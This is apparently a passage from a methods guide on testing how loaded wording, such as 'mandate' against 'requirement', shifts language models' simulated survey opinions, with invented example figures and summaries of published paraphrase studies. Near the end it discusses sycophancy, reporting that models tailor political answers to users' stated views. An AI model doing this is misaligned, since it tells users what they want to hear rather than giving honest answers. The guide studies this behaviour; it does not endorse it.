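Some repeats are still useful. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that random variation can look like an effect of the prompt when each prompt gets only one answer. This matters less when 200 personas answer each question, because the random variation averages out. But a tester who wants to know whether a particular persona changed sides needs several answers from it.

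The number of templates needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If the drops vary as much as in the example, a test needs about 9 templates to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, 20 for 3 points and 43 for 2 points. A dozen templates would be enough for an effect of about 4 points. The tester can use a small pilot to estimate roughly how much the drops vary, then collect new answers for the real test.

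### Is it more than a harmless rewording would do?

With enough answers, almost any rewording produces a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "yes" answers was 87.0 percent without the dots and 94.8 percent with them. They collected 168,700 answers to each question, so chance can't explain the difference. (The caption of their figure ends the second question with "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only change.)

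One solution is to compare a new question with a set of harmless rewordings. The tester estimates the share of "yes" answers for each question, finds the harmless version whose share is closest to the new question's, and counts the difference as meaningful only if even that gap is too large to be explained by chance.

In the flu-vaccine example, support in the eight "requirement" questions runs from 48 to 65 percent. Six of the eight "mandate" results are within that range, and the other two are 1 and 4 points below it. By this standard, most of the "mandate" results can't be distinguished from the effect of a harmless rewording, although support drops fairly consistently in the matched pairs.

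"Mandate" tends to lower support by about 7 points, while the choice of template can change it by up to 17. In a single "mandate" question, the phrasing of the whole sentence is therefore likely to matter more than that word. The word is likely to matter more across hundreds of different questions, because its effects would add up in one direction while the template differences tended to average out.

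The method of Acharyya and colleagues also depends on careful paraphrasing. A single template that changes the policy can widen the range attributed to harmless rewording enough to hide a real effect. The placebo pair is less vulnerable because the tester can analyse "yearly" and "annual" in the same way as the key words, template by template. If the placebo effect is 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3, a 7-point effect of "mandate" stands out. If the interval runs from −6 to 8, the test is too imprecise to show that "mandate" differs from any other small wording change.

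### Correct for testing several words or models

Testers rarely stop at one comparison because adding another word pair or model is easy, but each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that the expense of recruiting people limits how many variations researchers try, while with language models they can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers.

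Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose four word pairs give these results:

| p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.016 | 0.0167 | Yes |
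| 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.20 | Not compared | No |

Taken alone, the third pair would have counted as a finding. Zhan and colleagues applied Holm's method separately to each of their experiments. In the first experiment, three of the five alternative wordings still differed significantly from the standard instruction after this correction.

The correction should cover every comparison that the tester could have reported as the main result. If the tester registered one prediction about "mandate" for one model, that test needs no correction. If the tester runs five models and plans to highlight the one with the largest effect, the correction should count all five. Averaging the models first would avoid the correction but could hide differences between them. In Helm and Priebe's study, for example, one of the 8B models from Mistral and Qwen preferred sneakers and the other preferred boots.

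Correcting for more tests also raises the minimum number of templates, because the smallest possible p-value has to fall below the strictest threshold. Four tests need at least eight matched pairs, and ten tests need at least nine. With 12 templates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005, which allows up to 102 tests.

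## Compare the result with published paraphrase tests

A paraphrase spread of 5 points is hard to judge on its own. Published tests have measured how supposedly harmless rewording affects other models, but their headline results range from answers that barely change to answers that almost never agree. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers changed and how they counted. A tester should therefore compare the flu-vaccine results with the published test that has the most similar design, which may not be the one with the most striking result.

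### One paraphrase of each survey question

Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model every question in its original form and in eleven altered forms, repeating each form 25 times, for a total of 167,400 answers.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote both the synonym versions and the full paraphrases, one of which shortened a long item about what matters in life to "How important is family to you?" followed by a request for a rating. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answers had exactly the same distribution as its answers to the original:

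| Model | After five synonyms | After a full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 44% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 65% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 2% |

The averages are 50 percent for synonyms and 36 percent for paraphrases. Eight of the nine models did better with the synonyms, even though five words changed at once.

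Randomness probably explains part of the smallest models' low scores, but not every mismatch. On the ten-point questions, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 gave almost the same answer every time, so a mismatch there means the rewording changed the answer. The design didn't include a second batch of answers to the original questions, which would have separated the two causes for the other models.

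The combined share of refusals and invalid answers also rose when the questions were paraphrased, from 6.5 to 35.5 percent for Yi-1.5 and from 11.6 to 28.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each question had only one paraphrase, so these results can't show how far answers vary across a dozen templates.

### Five paraphrases of a yes-or-no question

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used a design closer to the flu-vaccine test in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*. They had GPT-4o mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each, and one of the two researchers checked the output. Five models then answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at a temperature of zero.

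For each question, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer. The average was about 91 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 90 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent.

These figures sound better than they are. With five paraphrases, 91 percent means an average of 0.45 inconsistent answers per question, so up to 45 percent of the questions could have had a paraphrase that changed the answer.

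A model can also look consistent because it nearly always says "yes". If it says "yes" 90 percent of the time regardless of the question, two of its answers will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between original questions and paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three more consistent models but 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

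However, some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. One version of "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" was "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?", which specifies who should act. Another asked whether students should "have the right" to attend without paying. Both count as new questions under the sorting rules for the flu-vaccine test, so fewer answers would probably have changed if every paraphrase had kept the original meaning.

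### Subtract the changes that happen anyway

*BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question, and also repeated requests without rewording them. Answers differed 7.00 percent of the time between two wordings and 4.17 percent of the time between two identical requests. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

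The remaining 2.83 points can still hide large shifts. Suppose a model agrees with a statement with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. The disagreement between the wordings, minus the average disagreement within each of them, is

$$\left[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\right]-\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

A 10-point shift in the chance of agreement adds only 1 point of disagreement. If the wordings are about equally random, an extra 2.83 points could mean that the chance of agreement shifted by about 17 points on every statement, or that answers flipped completely on about 3 statements in 100 and didn't change on the rest. The second explanation fits better, since models that repeat their answer 96 percent of the time have little room for moderate shifts.

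Even the extra disagreement is uncertain. In a related comparison using sets of three answers, the estimated effect of rewording was 4.25 points, with an interval from −0.53 to 8.97 points after accounting for having only eight models.

This correction matters most for small models. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, 2026) repeated multiple-choice exam questions word for word and found that small models typically answered only 50 to 85 percent of them consistently.

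### Stable synonyms and unstable sentences

Replacing a word often changes a model's answers less than restructuring the sentence does. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model to choose the more promising of two business models from an investor's point of view. They reworded the request in several ways and collected 20 answers to each version. Using synonyms changed the chance of choosing the first business model by 3.23 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.50 points. The version with restructured clauses differed from the others by 8.38 to 28.10 points.

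All of these figures come from one pair of texts, so they can't show what is typical. The synonym result was not significant, but with 20 answers per version, it doesn't rule out a three-point effect from harmless synonyms. "Mandate" could plausibly have an effect of that size in the flu-vaccine test, so the test needs the placebo pair to check whether harmless synonyms shift the tested model's answers as much.

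*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of stability. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They paraphrased the statements by translating them into German and back with the translation program DeepL. Average answers to the official and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French.

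But a correlation doesn't reflect shifts that affect all answers equally. If "mandate" lowered support for every policy by 7 points, answers under "mandate" and "requirement" would correlate perfectly. A similar shift may have happened here. With the reworded English statements, four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. For comparison, the most left-wing and most right-wing models were only 1.4 points apart under the official wording.

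Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't treat those shifts as pure effects of wording, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. The translation program may also have altered many statements in a similar way. But the result is a reason not to assume that paraphrase effects always cancel out over a long questionnaire. It is another reason to have more than one person write the templates.

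### Negation and requests for agreement

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a described loss, given how ordinary people would understand a word such as "landscaping". They used 138 scenarios and worded the question in nine forms. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model produced the same verdict with all nine forms.

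Four of the nine forms contained "not", "disagree" or both. One asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered. A model that said "yes" to every form would contradict itself, even though its answer never changed. Several models came close to this, and three of them gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios when asked the simplest form of the question.

The "disagree" form produced the minority verdict in 1,256 of the 2,070 combinations. The plain form, ending in "yes or no", did so in 188, and the form ending in "no or yes" in 275. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four forms that most often produced minority verdicts, the share of unanimous results rose to 33 percent. That is still low, but one of the remaining five forms contained a negation, and most of the models had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. GPT-4,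 the main exception, gave the same verdict with at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) separated synonyms from more disruptive changes to yes-or-no questions. Many models had particular trouble with antonyms, which require the answer to reverse. Many also said "yes" more often when the question contained an expression that sought agreement. Some of these tendencies were present before the models' final stages of training, which did not fully remove them.

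The finding about agreement may not hold for the newest models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) measured how 45 models responded when a user ended a sentence with a short tag seeking agreement. The effect ranged from 32 points more agreement to 32 points less. In each family, it went from positive in older models to negative in newer ones, from +7 to −32 for Claude and from +4 to −28 for GPT.

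The choice of tag also matters. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), 103 of 106 models agreed more often with a sentence ending in "maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?". The average difference across all 106 models was 27 points. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?", so neither tag belongs in a neutral template.

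### Rigid scoring explains only part of it

Rigid scoring may cause some of this sensitivity, and Hua and colleagues blame it for much of what researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six sets of questions. On a science test, the average rank correlation between four models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a second model judged the answers. On a maths test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge.

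This is a good explanation for unstable scores on tests with correct answers. It explains less of the variation in opinion:

- Rupprecht and colleagues' program read every answer correctly in a sample they had labelled by hand, and 96 percent of all the answers were valid.
- Alhetelah and Ahmad allowed only three one-word answers, which leaves little to misread.
- Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and had to discard one of the 3,712 replies in their main test.
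- Purushothama and colleagues used the probability of the first word, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. But they also read all 1,242 replies from Llama 70B and found only 14 that might not have picked one of the options offered.

An average can also stay stable while individual answers change. People marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 very hard science questions, each asked under twelve templates. Only 52 percent of the questions received the same mark every time, but the model's overall accuracy barely changed because wrong answers that became right made up for right answers that became wrong. In a simulated survey, total support could likewise stay at 60 percent while many personas changed sides.

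Using a judge model still makes sense when replies are long, but it adds another prompt whose wording may matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this by varying the judge's instructions, for example between "Act as a judge" and "You are an expert evaluator".

Bad paraphrases can also make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the incomplete opening of a survey question to paraphrase, and misunderstood it. None of its five paraphrases could be answered with the original options, so better scoring could not have fixed a test that used them. When the model also saw the options, all five of its new paraphrases worked.

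### Size and age of the models

Early tests suggested that models were very sensitive to wording. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study in which Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity. That many paraphrases can measure very precisely how much answers vary within a scenario, but five scenarios are few to generalise from.

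*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) includes a human comparison, which most of these tests lack. It used 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, with three ChatGPT paraphrases of each. On a sample of 50 statements, six students' answers to the originals and to one paraphrase had an average kappa of 0.90, so people weren't perfectly consistent either. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 and Llama 2 7B scored 0.52.

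Negation was harder for both the students and the models. A perfectly consistent respondent would reverse every answer when the question was negated, giving a kappa near −1. The students reached −0.69, and the best model reached −0.36.

Larger models generally gave steadier answers in both this study and Rupprecht and colleagues' test, but size doesn't reliably predict how steady a model is across model families. Phi-3.5-mini matched its original answers far more often than the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training and reasoning design matter more than size, but they can't establish this from their data because the developers of four of their five models haven't disclosed the sizes.

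Newer models also seem steadier. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' English test, the correlation between official and reworded statements was 0.81 for GPT-3.5, 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. In Spanish it was 0.82, 0.90 and 0.97. A tester therefore shouldn't use results from GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 to excuse a large spread in a current model. Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old by now, and GPT-5.2 has had successors.

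### What spread is ordinary

Harmless rewording seems to change roughly 5 to 10 percent of a large, instruction-trained model's answers to yes-or-no opinion questions. Some of those answers would have changed even if the same wording had been repeated. Synonyms tend to be at the lower end of the range and full paraphrases at the upper end.

The type of question makes some difference. Kamal and colleagues tested four model families on factual questions and on questions about opinions and values. These are the average shares of answers that matched the most common one:

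| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |

Their paraphrases changed the instruction around the question but not the survey item, so rewording the item could have a larger effect. Longer tasks may also be less stable. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged people's behaviour in online posts under five equivalent instructions, and in most cases four of the five led to the same judgement. The share of exact matches also fell as the number of answer options grew for nearly all of Rupprecht and colleagues' models.

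The share of answers that change limits how much support can change. If 8 percent of answers change, support can move by at most 8 points, and it moves less when some changes offset others. A 5-point difference between two templates is therefore ordinary, while one of 15 points or more deserves investigation.

In the invented flu-vaccine results, support was between 57 and 65 percent for seven of the eight "requirement" templates, an unremarkable range, but 48 percent for Template 5. The tester should check whether Template 5 produced more refusals and ask new readers whether it describes the same law, but shouldn't drop it just because its result is odd.

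These ranges are only a rough guide for simulated respondents, because Rupprecht and colleagues, Alhetelah and Ahmad, and the main test by Levy Yeyati and colleagues used no personas. A persona can change how a model responds to the form of a question. Without one, Qwen-2.5 showed no clear difference between languages on the Political Compass. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues had it answer as supporters of five Argentine political movements, its answers differed clearly between languages for four of them. The best baseline for a test with personas therefore comes from the tester repeating the same questions to the same personas.

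## Compare the result with published tests of loaded words

The flu-vaccine result also needs to be compared with tests that deliberately changed politically charged words. The closest match is POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built to study loaded terms and added premises.

### 115 pairs of contested terms

POLI-SHIFT covers ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two of these countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. Each combination has five matched pairs of questions in each of two answer formats, for a total of 115 pairs per format. In each pair, one question uses one side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants", and the other uses the opposing side's, such as "illegal immigrants".

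Ten models answered every version five times. Seven are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and three are closed (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). In the multiple-choice format, the models rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. In the free-text format, they wrote up to 50 words, and three of the ten models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) then placed each reply on a similar scale.

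Across all models and both formats, changing the terms moved the answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. This figure has no fixed equivalent in percentage points of support. If 74 percent of the answers moved from "strongly agree" to "agree", the average would fall by 0.74 points and the share agreeing wouldn't change. If the same answers moved from "agree" to the neutral midpoint, the share agreeing would fall by 74 points. For a direct comparison, a tester would also have to run the flu-vaccine questions on a five-point scale.

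The study had no placebo pair, so it can't show how much a neutral synonym would have changed the same answers. But the direction of the changes is good evidence that the terms did more than add noise. In free text, 7.2 percent of pairs changed sides in the predicted direction and only 0.3 percent in the opposite direction. If the new terms had only added noise, the two figures should have been similar.

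The table shows the average shift for each model, in points on the five-point scale. The last two columns are for added premises, such as a claim that immigration lowers wages:

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
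| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.55 |

Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the closed ones. The closed models differed widely, so their low average doesn't show that they all resist loaded words. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides on 20.9 percent of pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0 percent. The other two closed models did so on at most 0.9 percent.

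Recent models aren't reliably steadier either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, but it has the same multiple-choice shift as Mistral Large, from 2024. All three closed models are lighter than their developers' strongest ones and ran with reasoning turned off. The results could differ for a model that reasons before it answers.

### Answer format, premises and topics

For nine of the ten models, the terms had a larger effect in multiple choice than in free text, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted the opposite. A tester who collects only free-text answers may therefore underestimate a word's effect.

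The free-text figures are also less certain, especially for the closed models. Two scoring models agreed on whether a closed model's reply was for, against or neutral in only 40 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The scoring models weren't told which version of the question a reply answered, but a reply can reveal the version by repeating a phrase like "illegal immigrants", which might influence the score.

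Added premises had a larger average effect than terms, 1.14 points compared with 0.74, but the whole difference comes from free-text answers. In multiple-choice answers, terms had the larger effect on average and in six of the ten models.

The free-text premise questions probably exaggerate how far the models' opinions moved. One of them is "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers this question will describe harms from immigration, and the scoring will count that as a move against immigration. The multiple-choice version has a different problem, which is that a model can consistently agree with both sides' premises because they are separate claims. The flu-vaccine result should therefore be compared with the figures for terms.

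The effect of terms also varied by topic. It was largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and healthcare was in the upper half at 0.83. Immigration had the smallest effect, 0.28 points, even though "illegal immigrants" is probably one of the best-known loaded terms in English. A term's reputation for being loaded is evidently a poor guide to how much it changes a model's answers. The effect varied much less by country, with multiple-choice averages between 0.91 and 0.97 points for the six topics that all three countries shared.

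The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms are not strict synonyms, so these shifts include sensible reactions to differences in meaning. A language model generated the pairs, and the researchers reviewed them for political direction and relevance. The appendices print only a few examples, and none contrasts words for compulsion such as "mandate", "requirement" or "obligation". The researchers plan to release the full set once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

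### Do models copy the forbid/allow effect?

POLI-SHIFT shows that loaded terms change models' answers, but not whether they change them more than they change people's, because no survey respondents answered its paired questions. Tjuatja and colleagues had already worked on that comparison by starting with wording effects that earlier experiments had found in people.

One of these was the forbid/allow effect. For 40 pairs of questions, they subtracted the share of answers that said "yes" to forbidding something from the share that said "no" to allowing it. A positive result matches the human pattern, in which more people would refuse to allow something than would forbid it.

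Of the nine models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people, at 25 points. Five showed no significant effect. The other three were Llama 2 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and they had effects in the opposite direction of −60, −55 and −42 points.

Those negative figures may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", rather than the effect of the word "forbid". Suppose a model answers "yes" to 80 percent of questions, whatever they ask. It would answer "no" to allowing something 20 percent of the time and "yes" to forbidding it 80 percent of the time, which gives a result of −60. "Yes" was also the first option in both versions, so a tendency to choose the first option would have the same effect.

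The typo controls cast doubt on the one apparent success in reproducing human behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shifted by 25 points with "forbid", but they also shifted by 23 points when Tjuatja and colleagues scrambled letters inside the words of the same questions.

Some of the question pairs, like the voting pair described earlier, also change more than the verb. One pair in an earlier version of the paper by Tjuatja and colleagues changes the subject from advertisers using facial recognition to employers using it to track attendance. The study is therefore weak evidence about "forbid" itself, but good evidence that a test of loaded words needs a control.

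The study also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The Llama 2 chat models generally reacted less than the base models to loaded or leading wording, but more to typos, which people ignore. Where a typo or scrambled-letter control had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was on average 68 percent larger in the chat version.

A model can also match average human opinion without matching how people react to wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came almost equally close to Americans' answers in Pew's surveys, but the wording changes affected their answers very differently. A tester therefore still needs to run the "mandate" test, even if a model has reproduced earlier poll results.

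POLI-SHIFT didn't test "forbid" against "allow", so it doesn't show whether current models reproduce that effect. It does show that loaded terms still change the answers of models several generations newer than Llama 2. In its one comparison of two generations at the same size, loaded terms had almost the same effect on multiple-choice answers in Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Neutral words in American election questions

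A tester could also remove an evaluative word from a question that already contains one. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) did this with ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Unlike POLI-SHIFT's tests of loaded terms, theirs simulated respondents by giving three models 5,441 personas built from traits such as age, race and party.

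The researchers wanted to correct simulated respondents' tendency to choose socially approved answers. For example, those simulated by GPT-4.1 mini said that growing racial diversity makes the country a "better" place to live 43 percentage points more often than the survey's human respondents.

They reworded all ten questions in the third person, asking how "this respondent" would answer instead of what "you" think. In four questions, they also replaced evaluative words and changed the answer labels. They described the economy as "strong" or "weak" instead of "good" or "bad", and replaced the wording about diversity making the country "better" with "improves it as a place to live".

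The full rewording brought GPT-4.1 mini's answers on diversity 16 points closer to the human figure. However, the third person alone brought them 13 points closer, so the neutral words and new labels together added only about 3 points. Chapala and colleagues reported both versions for each question, which makes it possible to calculate this extra change for all three models. In the table, a negative number means that the neutral words and labels brought the share choosing the approved answer closer to the human share, and a positive number means that they moved it further away:

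| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting refugees | +2.9 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Reducing income inequality | −7.2 | −1.8 | +2.2 |
| Racial diversity | +3.5 | +11.3 | −2.9 |
| Average | −0.3 | +4.3 | −2.2 |

(The economy question has no socially approved answer, so it isn't in the table.)

Neutral words had no consistent benefit here. Each figure combines the effects of the new words and the new labels and comes from a single hand-written version, so none isolates the effect of a word. The human figures also come only from people who answered the original questions. Neutral wording might have changed their answers too, in which case moving the model closer to the old human figure would be a mistake.

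Changing "you" to "this respondent" had a clearer effect. On these three questions, it brought the models 8 to 12 points closer to the human figures on average, more than the neutral words did for any model. A tester should therefore use the same term, either "you" or "this respondent", in both the "mandate" and "requirement" versions of a matched pair.

### Why a loaded word might move the answers

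One explanation is that a model learns from its training text which opinions usually accompany a word. For example, it might associate "required" with approval of vaccine rules. The word could then shift the answer even when the rest of the question fully describes the policy.

A difference in meaning, such as the blame implied by "unprovoked" in the Ukraine pair, could have the same result and probably explains part of the POLI-SHIFT effect.

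The model may also be agreeing with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. The phrase "illegal immigrants" would suggest that the user favours strict immigration policy, and the model would give an answer that such a user would like. Models do adapt to politics that users state openly. When users in POLI-SHIFT introduced themselves as liberal or conservative, the gap between the answers the two groups received ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B.

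The models that adapted most to users' stated politics weren't always the ones most affected by loaded terms. Qwen had the largest gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users, but the terms affected its answers less than those of any other open-weight model. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the gap grew from 1.11 to 1.47 points, while the multiple-choice effect of terms hardly changed. If both effects came from pleasing the user, they would probably rise and fall together. This is only weak evidence against sycophancy, because a model might respond strongly to a stated view and still be poor at guessing a view from one word.

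### A design that separates the explanations

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that their design doesn't identify the cause. For the flu-vaccine pair, a tester could separate the explanations by changing two other things along with the key word:

- **The amount of detail.** Half of the questions are short. The other half specify who imposes the rule, the fine, the exemptions and whether a nurse could lose her job.
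- **The view of the person asking.** In half of the requests, the asker gives no view. In the other half, the asker states one, with support and opposition equally common under both key words.

As in the earlier comparison of short and long questions, an effect that comes from a difference in meaning should shrink when the question gives the details. If the model is guessing the asker's politics from the word, the effect should shrink when the asker states a view, because there is little left to guess. An effect that comes from learned associations should survive both changes. These invented results show the drop in support under "mandate", in percentage points:

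| | Asker gives no view | Asker states a view |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 8 | 6 |
| Detailed question | 5 | 3 |

Here, about 3 points would come from different ideas of the law and 2 from agreeing with the asker. The last 3 would fit learned associations, but could also come from a difference in meaning that the added details didn't cover.

This design needs more templates than the basic test because subtracting one word effect from another combines the uncertainty in both. If the drops vary as much across templates as in the earlier flu-vaccine example, detecting a 3-point difference between two word effects takes nearly 40 templates, compared with 20 for a single 3-point effect. Using the same templates in all four conditions should reduce that number.

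The model may also simply agree with whatever view the asker states. Support would then be near 100 percent for half of the askers and near zero for the other half, so the key word could change little. The word's effect would seem to shrink even if sycophancy had not caused that effect. A mild statement such as "I lean towards supporting rules like this" makes such uniform agreement less likely, and the tester should check that support stays well away from both extremes.

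An easier first step is to show the model each version of the question in a new conversation and ask whether the person who wrote it probably supports the law. If the model gives the same answer for "mandate" and "requirement", it is probably not using the word to guess the asker's view.

### What to expect from "mandate"

None of these studies reports a result for "mandate" against "requirement". POLI-SHIFT's unreleased questions might include the pair, perhaps under healthcare, so a tester should check them when they become available. Until then, testers can base their expectations about this pair only on results for other words.

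The word "mandate" is more likely to lower support than to raise it. POLI-SHIFT reports two average term effects for each model, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. The limited human evidence also points weakly towards less support for a "mandate".

The drop will probably be smaller than POLI-SHIFT's averages. POLI-SHIFT pairs one side's vocabulary with the other's, whereas supporters and opponents of vaccine rules both say "mandate". The flu-vaccine templates also specify the state law and the fine, so the two words are less likely to suggest different policies.

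The 0.28-point effect for immigration may be a better guide than the overall average of 0.74. If a third of the answers that moved by one step also switched between supporting and not supporting the policy, a 0.28-point shift would change support by about 9 percentage points. As a rough guess, a drop of 0 to 10 percentage points would be unsurprising, and the invented 7-point drop falls within that range. A 20-point drop would be a reason to check whether the templates describe different laws under the two words.

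Results will probably differ a lot between models. On multiple-choice questions, the average effect of terms was almost ten times as large for DeepSeek V4 Flash as for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

If "mandate" has no effect, the tester needs to know whether the set-up could have detected one. One way to check is to run "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" with the same personas and settings, since people's answers to the two wordings differ by about 40 points in the General Social Survey. If the model shows that gap, the lack of effect from "mandate" is more believable. If it doesn't, the set-up may be too insensitive, or the model may not react to wording as people do.

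However, the welfare experiment is famous and may be described often in a model's training data. A model could reproduce the gap by repeating memorized results, without being sensitive to less famous words. A less well-known pair would be a useful second check, such as Rasinski's "law enforcement" and "halting the rising crime rate", whose results differed by 14 points in 1986.

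## Decide how far to trust simulated opinion

Once a tester knows how "mandate" changes a model's answers, what those answers can be used for depends on three properties. Answers are stable if they stay about the same when someone repeats the question or rewords it in a way that shouldn't matter. They are accurate if they match what people would say. They have human-like sensitivity if rewording the question shifts them in the same direction as people's answers and by about the same amount.

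### Each property can occur without the others

Suppose a split ballot finds that 62 percent of people support the flu-vaccine "requirement" and 57 percent support the "mandate". Four invented models give these averages:

| | "Requirement" | "Mandate" | Range across templates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 57% | Not measured |
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 2 |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 2 |
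| Model C | 60% | 59% | 2 |
| Model D | 62% | 57% | 20 |

Model A is stable but has neither of the other properties. Model B reproduces the 5-point drop exactly but overstates support by 18 points under both wordings. Model C comes within 2 points of human support under both wordings but misses most of the drop. Model D is right on average across templates, but a single template could be off by 10 points or more.

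Accuracy and sensitivity do have one connection. If $m$ is the model's support and $h$ is people's, the model's errors under the two wordings differ by

$$(m_{\text{req}}-h_{\text{req}})-(m_{\text{man}}-h_{\text{man}})=d_{\text{model}}-d_{\text{people}}$$

where $d$ is the drop from "requirement" to "mandate". If the model's support drops by 15 points and people's by 5, the two errors are 10 points apart, so at least one of them is 5 points or more. A badly wrong word effect therefore proves that some level of support is wrong too. A correct word effect proves nothing about the levels, as Model B shows.

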